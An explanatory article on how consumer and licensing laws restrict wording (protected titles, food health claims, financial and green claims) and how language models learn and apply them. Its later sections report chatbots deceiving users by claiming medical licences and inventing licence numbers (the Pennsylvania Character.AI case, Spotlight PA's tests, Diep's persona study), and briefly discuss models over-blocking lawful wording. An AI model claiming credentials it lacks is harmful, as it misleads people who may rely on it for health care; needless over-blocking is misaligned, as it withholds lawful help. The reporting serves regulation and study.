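# Restricted terms and regulated claims in language models: how local legal rules on wording are learned, looked up, checked and tested

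## What restricted terms and regulated claims are, and how they vary by country

A restricted term is a word, title, abbreviation or mark that the law allows only for certain people or products, or under certain conditions, such as "dietitian" in the UK. A regulated claim is a statement about a product or service that is lawful only if an authority has approved it, the seller can substantiate it, or it appears with required wording. "Supports immunity" on a yoghurt pot is an example. Most of these rules come from consumer protection law and professional licensing, and each country has its own.

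Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft text that these rules govern, such as labels, product pages, clinic biographies and fund brochures. A phrase that is routine in one country can be an offence in another, but a person who asks for a product description may not say where the product will be sold, and the model still has to produce some wording.

Countries also differ in how they regulate advertising. According to Chambers' *Advertising & Marketing 2025* (2025), a legal guide to close to 20 jurisdictions, some rely on general consumer law, some write detailed rules for particular practices, and some leave much of the regulation to self-regulatory bodies. Some require most advertising to be approved before publication, while others require this for hardly any. The guide recommends hiring local counsel for each campaign, advice that comes from a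 law firm but reflects real variation between countries.

### Four families of rule

The clearest example of a restricted term is a protected title, which only people holding a given licence or registration may use of themselves. In the UK, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) keeps the statutory register for 16 professions. "Dietitian" is the only food and nutrition title that the law protects, according to the British Dietetic Association (BDA) page *What is a dietitian?*. The protection also covers the spelling "dietician", according to the Association for Nutrition's *Nutrition Professions Comparison Document* (2024). Anyone may use "nutritionist", so the BDA cannot spend time pursuing the thousands of online nutrition courses it has found, many of which a student can finish within a couple of days, according to its page *Check HCPC registration*. Qualified nutritionists can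 join a voluntary register and use the letters RNutr.

In Britain, HCPC's *The professions* lists nine protected titles for psychologists, including "clinical psychologist" and "sport and exercise psychologist", but the word "psychologist" alone is not protected. A single letter can determine whether a title is protected. "Art therapist" is a protected title but "arts therapist" is not, according to HCPC's *'Art therapist' as protected title*.

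Australia's rules are nearly the reverse. Its Health Practitioner Regulation National Law reserves the word "psychologist" on its own for registered practitioners, while dietetics is outside the national registration scheme and relies on a professional association's credential. In Quebec, "nutritionist" is a reserved title. A model that has learned "psychologist is protected, nutritionist is not" as a general fact about English will therefore be wrong about "psychologist" in London and "nutritionist" in Montreal.

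Health claims on food have the most elaborate regulatory system. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) defines a health claim as anything that "states, suggests or implies" a relationship between a food and health. Such a claim may appear on a label or in an advertisement only if the European Commission has authorised it, after a scientific assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The main list of permitted claims is in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012). It includes the statement that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system, for foods that contain enough of the vitamin. The Commission still makes decisions about the list, and in a regulation of 26 May, the European Commission (2026) formally refused to add another claim. Great Britain kept this system when it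 left the EU and now runs its own register, while Northern Ireland still follows the EU's.

In the United States, by contrast, a dietary supplement may carry a "structure/function" claim without prior approval. Such a claim describes how an ingredient affects the normal structure or working of the body. The maker must hold evidence for the claim, notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of first marketing the product with it, and print a disclaimer. The disclaimer begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and adds that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Claims about disease fall under much stricter rules, and an unauthorised one can legally make the product an unapproved drug.

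The UK and the US regulate similar words about promised investment returns, but by different means. Under guidance in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications*, a firm should not describe a product feature as "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure", or use a similar term, unless two conditions hold. The term must be able to describe the feature fairly and clearly without misleading anyone, and the firm must present, prominently enough, any other information the customer needs for that to be true. The regulator's *BCOBS 2.2 The fair, clear and not misleading rule* applies the same guidance to banking and payment services. A fixed-rate savings account could presumably meet both conditions, but it is hard to see how an ordinary share fund could.

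The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* bars "promissory" statements outright, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), from July, restates that this standard applies to all of a member's communications. Rule 2210 has also long barred firms from predicting or projecting performance, with three exceptions: mathematical examples that don't forecast the performance of an actual investment, analysis tools that meet a separate FINRA rule, and price targets in analysts' research reports.

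In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, for projected performance and targeted returns. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes the conditions. A firm needs written policies designed to ensure that the communication suits its audience's likely finances and objectives. It must also give the audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where each figure came from. State securities regulators had wanted tighter limits for retail investors, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*. Promissory statements are still banned, so a firm may now be able to tell a suitable audience "we target 8% a year" but still cannot say "you will earn 8% a year".

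The last family is certification and environmental wording. Under US federal rules, a packaged food can be described as "organic" only if at least 95 per cent of its ingredients, excluding water and salt, are organic. A product with at least 70 per cent may be described as "made with" named organic ingredients. The EU also uses a 95 per cent threshold for a food sold under the name, but its rule extends to "bio" and "eco", alone or in combination, and applies across the Union's languages. Translating a German label that starts with *Bio-* therefore carries a restricted term into another language, even if the translator doesn't notice.

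The EU has recently become much stricter about broader green claims. Directive (EU) 2024/825, which member states were to apply from 27 September 2026, adds several practices to the EU's blacklist of unfair commercial conduct. These include generic claims such as "eco-friendly" or "green" from traders who cannot demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They also include sustainability labels not backed by a certification scheme or public authority, and claims that a product is climate neutral based on carbon offsets. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, which are non-binding guidance, also warn against unqualified general claims. However, they accept offset claims if the seller can account for the reductions and discloses any that will not occur for two years or more. A T-shirt labelled "carbon neutral" because of purchased offsets can therefore be lawful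 in the US but prohibited in the EU.

### A rule as a function

All of these rules share a structure. The verdict on a piece of wording depends on six things:

*verdict = f(expression, speaker, product, audience, place, date)*

and it takes one of three values: allowed, forbidden, or allowed on conditions. The easiest way to see what each argument does is to change it and hold the other five still.

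Rules on wording can depend on what an expression conveys as well as the word used. The Standing Committee on the Food Chain and Animal Health's *Guidance on the Implementation of Regulation N° 1924/2006* (2007) classes "contains lycopene" as a nutrition claim, because it only names a substance, but "contains antioxidants" as a health claim, because "antioxidants" describes something the substance does in the body. The rules also cover pictures and symbols. Much of the law also covers implied claims, which convey a restricted meaning without using the restricted term. HCPC's *Misuse of title* describes the British offence as using a protected title "with intent to deceive (whether clearly or by implication)", so an unregistered person may commit it without writing the title down.

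The rules can depend on who is speaking, even within one country and industry. FINRA's Rule 2210 binds broker-dealers, while investment advisers follow the SEC's own marketing rule, so a firm registered as both has to know in which capacity it is speaking. A securities lawyer told Almazora that the new exception borrows the marketing rule's conditions nearly word for word, but the SEC said in its approval order that disclosures meeting the marketing rule will not automatically satisfy Rule 2210.

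Whether a claim is allowed can depend on the product. In the EU, a "reduced fat" claim requires at least 30 per cent less fat than comparable foods. But guidance from the Standing Committee on the Food Chain and Animal Health ruled out the claim for bread whatever the percentage, because bread has so little fat that the reduction would make no difference to anyone's diet.

Some rules depend on the audience. Almazora reports that projected returns will generally not be permissible in material aimed at the general public. The FCA accepts that a communication to a professional client may need less information than one to a retail customer.

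A model that learns from a fixed body of text can miss later changes to a rule. FINRA first proposed its projections exception in 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission stayed that approval days later. FINRA refiled in February 2026, and the commission approved an amended text in October. A model whose training text ended between the 2024 approval and the stay could have learned of an approval that was no longer in force. A rule can also take effect on a different day from its approval, so even an accurate news story about the approval may not establish what a broker can print now.

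Many of the terms in these examples are allowed only under certain conditions. An EU food label can call a product "light" only if it has at least 30 per cent less of something than similar foods, the comparison covers a range of foods including other brands, and the label states what makes the food light, as in "light – 50% less sugars". A model that answers only "yes, you can say light" leaves out these conditions, which are the most useful part of the rule.

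### Lists and standards

The legal form of a rule matters as much as its content, because different forms demand different kinds of competence from a model.

An authorised list is a register of permitted claims under which any claim not listed is forbidden. To apply one, a model has to recognise when a claim is missing from the list. Under the EU's list of nutrition claims, for example, "super light" is unlawful because it isn't listed, and so is "as much as", according to the Standing Committee on the Food Chain and Animal Health. Nothing in the wording of these phrases shows that they are unlawful, and a model learns what is normal on a label from text written all over the world, much of it for markets where such phrases are allowed. Searching the list isn't enough either, because the European Commission extended the conditions for a permitted health claim to any wording that has the same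 meaning for consumers. Somebody still has to judge whether "keeps your defences working normally" means the same as the entry for vitamin C.

Testing this ability is easy to get wrong. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) took authorised claims from the British and EU registers, machine-translated them, and asked seven models of the time, in 21 languages, whether the available evidence supported each one. Accuracy was 96 to 97 per cent in English and 88 to 90 per cent in Persian. These results are useful for comparing languages, but every claim in the set was authorised, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 per cent. Garg and Fetzer acknowledge that the task was to recognise supported claims, not to tell authorised claims from rejected ones. The models were also asked about the evidence for a claim, not whether it was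 on the list. A test of whether a model knows an authorised list needs to include plausible claims that are not on it.

Under a banned list, by contrast, anything not listed is permitted, subject to the general law. Protected titles and the EU blacklist, which now includes neutrality claims based on offsets, both work this way. Some bans cover a type of content rather than a word, such as Australia's ban on testimonials in advertising for regulated health services. When a word is banned, a simple text search will find most breaches, but it will miss implied ones and flag innocent uses, such as a newspaper article about dietitians.

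Open standards don't list specific terms. EU law forbids nutrition and health claims that are "false, ambiguous or misleading", and the European Parliament and Council chose as the benchmark an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They added that this is not a statistical test and that national courts are to use their own judgment about how such a consumer would typically react. The UK advertising code also relies heavily on this kind of standard. To apply it, a model has to predict how a reader will interpret a sentence, and then how a regulator or judge will expect that reader to interpret it. Language models may well be better at this than at remembering lists, since so much of their training text shows how people interpret language. But that is hard to show, because competent lawyers can disagree about the answer.

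Most real rules combine a list of specific wording with an open standard. The FCA's guidance on "guaranteed" names particular words and applies an open standard to them. The EU's food rules combine a closed list of authorised claims with a general ban on misleading ones, so an authorised claim is still unlawful in a misleading context.

### One yoghurt label in five places

A hypothetical strawberry yoghurt contains the usual live yoghurt cultures, one added strain of *Lactobacillus*, and enough vitamin C from the fruit to meet each country's threshold for mentioning it. The marketing team wants the lid to read "Probiotic. Supports immunity."

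On the Commission's reading, neither half of the wording is allowed in the EU. The 2007 guidance classed "contains probiotics" as a health claim because the word implies a benefit. The Commission points to the World Health Organization's definition of probiotics, which includes a health benefit. An association of producers complained that the word merely describes an ingredient and that the Commission's position amounts to a ban. In December 2024, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission deals with the labelling of foodstuff* found the Commission's interpretation reasonable. It also records that the Commission had by then rejected every application for a probiotic health claim, following negative opinions from EFSA. So the list has no entry that permits "supports immunity" as a statement about the bacteria. The lid can carry the vitamin C claim. The added strain can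 still appear by name in the ingredients list, since the EU definition of a claim excludes mandatory information.

Czechia departs from this. The 2007 guidance has no formal legal status, and several member states have written their own guidelines. According to Nutrition Insight's *Harmonizing probiotics labeling*, an account from the industry's side, the Czech guidelines allow "contains probiotics" as a nutrition claim if the product meets the conditions for such claims. The treatment of the immunity half doesn't change, because the authorised list binds every member state.

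EU member states treat the word "probiotic" in several different ways in law. NutraIngredients' *Supplements 101 biotic regulations in the European Union* (2026) lists Denmark and France as allowing it on food supplements to characterise the product, Italy as allowing it on conditions, and eight other states, including Czechia and Spain, as also allowing it. Denmark treated "probiotic" as the category name that a supplement must carry anyway, which takes it outside the definition of a claim, according to Nutrition Insight's *Danish approval of probiotic category term may signal pan-European adoption*. Italy had earlier tried to have *probiotico* recognised as a generic descriptor, but met general disagreement at a Commission working group, according to the UK government's *Update from the European Commission's Working Group meeting on health claims* (2015).

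The European Ombudsman declined to decide whether these national positions are lawful. It added only that if some states were breaking EU law, the breach would be theirs and it would be up to the Commission to pursue it. A model can therefore cite an authority for either answer about Czechia, "allowed" or "forbidden". The better answer gives the national position and mentions that the Commission disagrees with it.

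Nutrition Insight reports that Great Britain accepts "probiotic" as a non-specific health claim, but only next to the authorised claim that live yoghurt cultures improve lactose digestion. It reports the same rule for Belgium, Portugal and France. Yoghurt is one of the few products that can meet this condition, and a capsule containing only the added strain could not. The immunity statement must again be the one about vitamin C, here taken from the British register.

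The United States has no legal definition that reserves "probiotic", so the word may appear if it is true and not misleading. "Supports immunity" is a structure/function claim. It needs evidence but no FDA disclaimer, because the yoghurt is a conventional food and not a supplement. In 2010 the dairy company Dannon settled with the Federal Trade Commission over advertising that its DanActive drink helped people avoid colds and flu. That case is a good guide to where an immunity-support claim becomes a disease claim. The marketing team could keep the original lid if it has solid trials on the added strain. Otherwise, the vitamin C is a safer basis for the immunity claim.

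Australia's rules fall somewhere in between. The Food Standards Code does not reserve the word "probiotic", and yoghurts there carry it, though in some contexts the word itself could count as a reference to health. The Code classes the immunity statement as a general level health claim. To support it, the seller can rely on a relationship between a food and a health effect that the Code already lists, or establish one through a systematic review of the evidence and notify the regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand. The seller can choose the exact wording, but the label must present the effect in the context of a healthy, varied diet. The yoghurt must also pass a nutrient score that penalises sugar and saturated fat, so a sweet enough strawberry yoghurt might not qualify.

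| Where the pot is sold | "Probiotic" | The immunity claim | Wording that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission's reading | Forbidden | Only as an authorised claim for a nutrient | "Vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system." |
| Czechia | Allowed on conditions, as a nutrition claim | As in the rest of the EU | "Contains probiotics. Vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system." |
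| Great Britain | Allowed only beside the lactose claim | Only as an authorised claim for a nutrient | "Probiotic: live cultures in yoghurt improve lactose digestion of the product in people who have difficulty digesting lactose. Vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system." |
| United States | Allowed if true and not misleading | Allowed with evidence, no prior approval | "Probiotic yoghurt. A good source of vitamin C, which supports immunity." |
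| Australia | Not reserved; context matters | Allowed on conditions | "With probiotic cultures. Contains vitamin C, which supports normal immune function as part of a healthy, varied diet." |

Different rules apply in several countries when the same bacteria are sold in a capsule. France allows supplements that meet certain conditions to use "probiotic" together with the phrase "contributes to the balance of the intestinal flora", according to Citeline's *France Becomes Latest EU Member To Allow 'Probiotic' Label For Dietary Supplements*. The US disclaimer becomes compulsory. In Australia, the capsule would normally count as a therapeutic good, which falls under a different regulator with its own list of permitted statements.

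### The model as speaker and as drafter

A model can relate to a restricted term in two ways. One is by applying the term to itself, as when a chatbot tells a user "I am a psychologist". The model clearly holds no licence anywhere, but how the law applies is less clear. The British offence requires a person to act with intent to deceive, which fits a human impostor much better than software. California's AB 489 addresses this kind of case directly.

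When a clinic manager asks for a staff biography, the model is drafting text for the client to use as its own. "Clinical psychologist" is correct for someone on the HCPC's register but may be a crime for someone who is not, and the model may not be able to tell from the request whether the person is registered. It can ask, or it can write the title and tell the manager to check the register. A draft like this usually passes through a person before it reaches the public, whereas a chatbot's reply goes straight to the user. Sometimes the law requires that a person approve the draft. FINRA, for example, generally requires a qualified principal at the firm to approve each retail communication before use.

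Many conversations involve neither relation. For example, someone who asks whether probiotics help the immune system wants to know what the studies found. The EU's claims rules cover only commercial communications, and the European Parliament and Council expressly excluded the press, scientific publications and dietary guidelines from health authorities. A model that avoids the word "probiotic" when explaining a clinical trial applies the rule outside its scope, which is an example of over-blocking (refusing, removing or flagging lawful wording).

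### Five steps, and where a model's knowledge of rules comes from

Between the request for a yoghurt label and a lawful lid there are five steps: notice, place, recall, apply, word.

Noticing means recognising that "probiotic" is a regulated word, even though it looks like an ordinary description of an ingredient. Placing means settling which law governs the text. If the user hasn't given the country, the model must make a jurisdiction inference, which is a guess, stated or silent, about the applicable law. The clues can mislead, since an English-language label priced in pounds could be for Leeds or for Belfast, which are under different registers. Recalling means having the current rule available, and applying means checking it against the facts, such as how much vitamin C is in the pot. Wording means keeping as much of the client's message as the law permits without conveying the forbidden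 meaning through a synonym or a drawing of a happy stomach. An early mistake undermines the later steps, so a model that assumes EU law for a yoghurt going to Ohio will apply the wrong rules however well it knows the EU list.

A model's knowledge of such rules can come from pretraining, fine-tuning or a system prompt. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which turns the model into an assistant or fits it to a particular job. A system prompt is the instructions that the company deploying the model places before the user's conversation. Garg and Fetzer, for example, used one to give each model the role of an expert on medical claims and to restrict its answers to 1 or 0.

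They also point out that a model produces likely continuations of its training text and does not check them against a vetted reference. A wording rule learned in pretraining therefore competes with every label, advertisement and biography in the training text that broke the rule or was legal somewhere else. A rule in the system prompt is current as long as someone keeps it updated. A broker could have added FINRA's fourth exception to its system prompt on the day it took effect, but a model trained the previous summer would have learned only the first three.

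## When a chatbot claims a protected title itself

A model's statements about its own credentials should be the easiest part of this subject. No chatbot holds a medical licence, so "I am a licensed doctor" is false in any country when a chatbot writes it about itself. Chatbots have still made this claim often enough that California passed a law against it and Pennsylvania went to court over it.

### Where the false licence comes from

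A model trained only to predict text is not specifically trained to describe itself accurately. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts what a helpful human assistant would write. If a user asks whether it is human, it will answer yes, because a human would. The same presumably applies to credentials. A psychiatrist whose patient asks about her licence normally has one, so a likely continuation of that conversation includes a licence number.

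Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant, and they usually train it to acknowledge that it is an AI. They also train it to follow instructions, which can include adopting a persona. On a role-playing site, another user may have written the persona. The two kinds of training conflict when somebody asks a doctor character where it went to medical school.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) measured how often models acknowledge being an AI when given a professional persona. Diep gave sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, either a neutral prompt or one of four professional personas. Each model then answered four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers with a neutral prompt, but in 36.2 per cent with a professional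 persona. The rate was 60.1 per cent for a financial adviser and 24.0 per cent for a neurosurgeon, falling to 3.8 per cent for the neurosurgeon's answers to the first question. In one conversation, Llama 4 Scout described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

The neurosurgeon prompt had already mentioned 25 years of experience, so the model did not invent its whole career. Diep did not ask for a licence and counted only whether an answer disclosed that it came from an AI, so an answer could fail the test without containing a false credential. The experiment is better evidence that models which can describe themselves accurately often stop doing so once they are given a role.

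A model's training may matter a good deal. Under the professional personas, the models' average rates ranged from 2.8 to 74.2 per cent, and model size explained very little of the difference. But Diep could not separate the effect of training from that of other differences between the models. A company that sells companionship also has a commercial reason to prefer a model that stays in character.

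The wording of the prompt matters. In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and acknowledgement rose from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4 per cent. This is a problem for companies that describe their characters as fiction, because giving the model the same description may make it less likely to correct a user who takes the character seriously.

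### Title, implied licence and practice

A regulator can usually prove misuse of a protected title by checking the sentence against the register. A chatbot can also imply that it has a licence without using the title, for example by putting letters after a character's name or mentioning "my patients". Title laws often cover this too, but someone has to judge what a reader would understand.

Whether someone is practising a profession depends on what they do. Someone who diagnoses depression and prescribes a drug may be practising medicine even if she says she isn't a doctor. Likewise, a chatbot that writes "I am an AI, not a doctor" before each diagnosis doesn't claim the title, but a regulator could still ask whether its operator is practising medicine.

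Two suits against OpenAI concern medical practice, and neither allegation depends on ChatGPT having called itself a doctor. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT led people to believe it could make medical diagnoses, according to *Character flaw*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott. In the other suit, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

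Advice can suggest competence even when the model makes no claim about itself. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models' answers to mental health questions, found that 85 per cent of 35,055 responses recommended consulting a professional. Only 11 per cent included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice, and 21 of the models included one in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. These figures show that a user can get a great deal of medical advice without the model mentioning its qualifications, but not that the models were breaking title laws, since omitting a disclaimer doesn't amount to claiming a title.

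### California's AB 489

California's title laws predate chatbots. They explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending. The committee cited a Character.AI character called "Therapist", which opened conversations by claiming to be a licensed and certified counsellor. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended the title laws to AI from 1 January 2026.

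The act defines a "health care profession" as any profession licensed or regulated under the division of California's Business and Professions Code on the healing arts, or under an initiative act that the division refers to. The definition covers physicians, dentists, nurses, physical therapists and veterinarians, but not lawyers or financial advisers, so a chatbot that claims to be an attorney has to be dealt with under other laws.

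The first operative clause assigns enforcement to the licensing board for the profession concerned. The board can seek an injunction or restraining order, and it keeps its other existing remedies. A chatbot whose characters claim to be doctors, dentists and nurses could therefore face separate action from the medical, dental and nursing boards.

The next clause extends existing bans on using "specified terms, letters, or phrases" to indicate or imply a licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them "in the advertising or functionality" of the product. Both the company that builds a system and the company that offers it to patients can be liable. It is less clear whether someone who creates a psychiatrist character on a role-playing site by writing a two-line description has "developed" an AI system.

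The act contains no list of titles, so a developer has to assemble one from the licensing laws of every profession in the division, which are worded differently. The Medical Practice Act restricts "doctor", "physician", "Dr." and "M.D." where they imply that the speaker is a licensed physician, while the psychology law covers titles and descriptions of services that include words such as "psychological" and "psychotherapy". These provisions also tend to end with a general phrase about other terms that imply a licence, so even a complete list would not settle every case. If the legislature amends one of these provisions, the rule for chatbots changes too, even if AB 489 does not.

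A separate clause prohibits any term, letter or phrase that indicates or implies that a licensed "natural person" is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments on offer. The April 2025 version mentioned only care and advice. The bill's author had in mind cases like a chat window labelled "nurse advice" with no nurse behind it. Disclosing that a system is an AI is not a complete defence. A chatbot that described itself as "an AI doctor, licensed in California" would probably not breach this clause, since the description makes clear that it is not a natural person, but it would still breach the clause on titles.

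The last clause makes each use of a prohibited term a separate violation. A human impostor might accumulate a handful of violations, while a popular chatbot character that introduces itself as a doctor in every conversation could accumulate tens of thousands.

The boards' interpretations may go further than the text of the act. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists "clinical terminology" among the things that could lead a consumer to believe that an AI system is acting as a licensed psychologist. The act does refer to phrases that imply a licence, and the board probably meant clinical terminology used as part of an impersonation. A chatbot can hardly discuss depression without such terminology, so if it were enough by itself, much ordinary health information would be at risk of violating the act.

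Other states restrict the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The laws it calls bans differ in design. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals and prohibits others from offering it through AI. Nevada restricts both systems programmed to provide mental health care and what companies may say about their systems' ability to provide it.

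Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is software with no licence, then takes them through eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. The company behind it would have a good case under California's AB 489. The disclosure would not help in Illinois, because the company would still be offering therapy without a licensed professional. A model that had learned only the Californian rule would therefore describe itself correctly but still be part of an unlawful service in Illinois.

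### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania had no chatbot law of either kind when it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. It relied instead on its decades-old Medical Practice Act. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) had already told regulators in every state that therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio were giving out fabricated licence numbers.

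The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the conversation at the centre of the case. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched the site for "psychiatry". He chose a character called "Emilie" from the many results. Her description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

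The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment to see if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had trained at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was fully registered with the UK's General Medical Council.

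He then asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. The chatbot said that it was, that it had done "a stint in Philadelphia", and that its licence number was PS306189, which is not a valid number for practising medicine in the state.

These exchanges fit the explanation above quite closely. The description supplied the role, and each question prompted another credential. The model claimed a British career first, and claimed a Pennsylvania licence only after the investigator had named the state. It may have produced whichever licence suited the conversation, in which case a user in Ohio would probably have got an Ohio one.

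The complaint has a single count, unlawful practice of medicine. The Medical Practice Act forbids anyone to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" without a licence, and the board can seek an injunction without showing that any individual was harmed. According to the Department of State, the company broke this law by letting a character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. The state's main evidence of practice is therefore the character's claim to a title. The offer of an assessment helps the state because it looks more like an offer to practise than "I am a doctor" does on its own.

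The state wants a preliminary injunction and a cease-and-desist order but no damages, according to Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), another law firm's commentary. Troutman reports that the company says its characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". A spokesperson quoted by LegalReader added that every chat has disclaimers saying that the character is not a real person and that users should treat whatever it says as fiction.

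This defence has some merit. Someone who picks a character from a menu on an entertainment site can reasonably expect fiction, and the company did not write Emilie's description. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* describes the character as user-created. But the character's claims contradicted the disclaimer, and the character was answering the user's questions. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce their trust in a chatbot. That experiment didn't involve false licences, so it is only indirect evidence on whether a disclaimer would counteract a specific claim to be licensed in the user's own state.

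The case has produced no reported ruling, and the defendant, Character Technologies, may not continue in its present form. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, potential litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but US law exempts government suits that enforce regulatory powers, so the filing need not stop Pennsylvania's case.

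Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the notice mentions the Pennsylvania action and lists conditions the states want any buyer to meet, including the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The notice is neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale, but the states might still obtain through the terms of a sale what Pennsylvania has asked a court to order. That would leave open whether a chatbot's operator can practise medicine.

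### Spotlight PA's test of ten chatbots

Character.AI was not unusual. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a similar investigation of other sites by the news organisation Spotlight PA, a month after the suit. Spotlight PA identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots from online articles and message boards. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, entered a description to generate one, then presented hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

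Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number when asked. One was "Dr. Jenna", a Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors". It said depression might be causing the symptoms described to it, claimed five years in practice and gave its licence number as 12345.

The Replika result is the most informative because it includes a comparison. When the reporter asked a newly created character whether it was a doctor, it replied that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it gave a false licence number. Kindroid explained its own result similarly, telling Spotlight PA that a model playing a physician makes up a plausible number to fit the role, as it would a patient history, and that the model cannot consult the medical board's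 register.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence under the same circumstances. That suggests general assistants can avoid this failure, but it is weak evidence of how reliably they do. White doesn't report how many conversations the reporter had with each system or which model versions the reporter used. "Dr. Jenna" was ready-made, while Replika and Nomi.AI require users to create their own characters. It is unclear from the article which kind the reporter used on Janitor and Kindroid. This matters because a company is surely more responsible for a doctor it promotes than for one a user has just made. "Five out of ten" is best read as a count of sites where the failure was easy to produce, and is little guide to how often ordinary users meet it.

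### One rule for every country?

A developer might give the model one general rule never to claim a human licence for itself. This works almost everywhere, because "I am a licensed physician" is false when a chatbot says it, whatever the place or date, unless a government starts licensing software. The model therefore doesn't need to infer a jurisdiction or recall a register. The rule also covers attorneys and financial advisers, whom AB 489 leaves out.

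A rule against claiming licensed titles depends on the model noticing that a title implies a licence. This is obvious for "doctor" but much less obvious for a British title such as "dietitian". A broader rule against claiming any human qualification or professional experience would avoid the problem. It would also stop a chatbot in London from calling itself a nutritionist, a title anyone there may use, but little is lost because the claim would be false anyway. Separate evidence is needed on whether a model trained on examples about doctors would extend the rule to dietitians.

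Even the broader rule has no effect on a character's name or on advertisements, which the company controls. A name like "Dr. Jenna" implies a licence before the model writes anything. The rule also permits everything the therapy bans prohibit, as long as the chatbot is honest about being software.

The rule would do the most damage in fiction. A novelist who asks for a surgeon's monologue needs a narrator who can mention her licence. AB 489 has no exception for fiction, but its clause on titles concerns words that indicate or imply possession of a licence, and a surgeon in a short story hardly implies that the software has one. Training simulations need similar freedom. A nursing student practising a difficult call to a consultant gains little if the simulated consultant keeps saying that it has no medical degree.

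A better rule would let a character have credentials within the story, but require the model to step out of the story when a user seems to be relying on them. Good triggers would be a question about whether the character is licensed in the user's own state, or a description of the user's own symptoms. But a role-player might type exactly what the Pennsylvania investigator typed. When the model can't tell, stepping out seems the better mistake, since it only briefly interrupts the role-play and may keep someone who is ill from relying on a doctor who doesn't exist. Diep's sentence about answering honestly is close to this rule, but a third of answers still had no acknowledgement when it was used, so a developer couldn't rely on the prompt alone.

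Product names cause a different problem. An app called "AI Therapist" makes clear that it isn't human, so California's clause about natural persons probably doesn't apply. The clause on titles might apply, depending on whether "therapist" alone implies one of the licences whose titles include the word. In Illinois the name could count as advertising therapy. In Britain "therapist" is unprotected but "art therapist" is a protected title, so adding a word to the name could create a legal problem. The general rule doesn't settle any of these questions, and a model following it might refuse to state the name of a lawful product.

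The rule also does not apply when a licensed psychologist asks a model to write a message to a patient and then signs it, because the model has claimed nothing about itself. The California Board of Psychology nevertheless tells its licensees to identify AI-generated content, to check it, and not to attribute it to themselves. An earlier California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to include a disclaimer in AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information if no human has reviewed them, so the correct wording can depend on whether the psychologist reviews the message after the model writes it.

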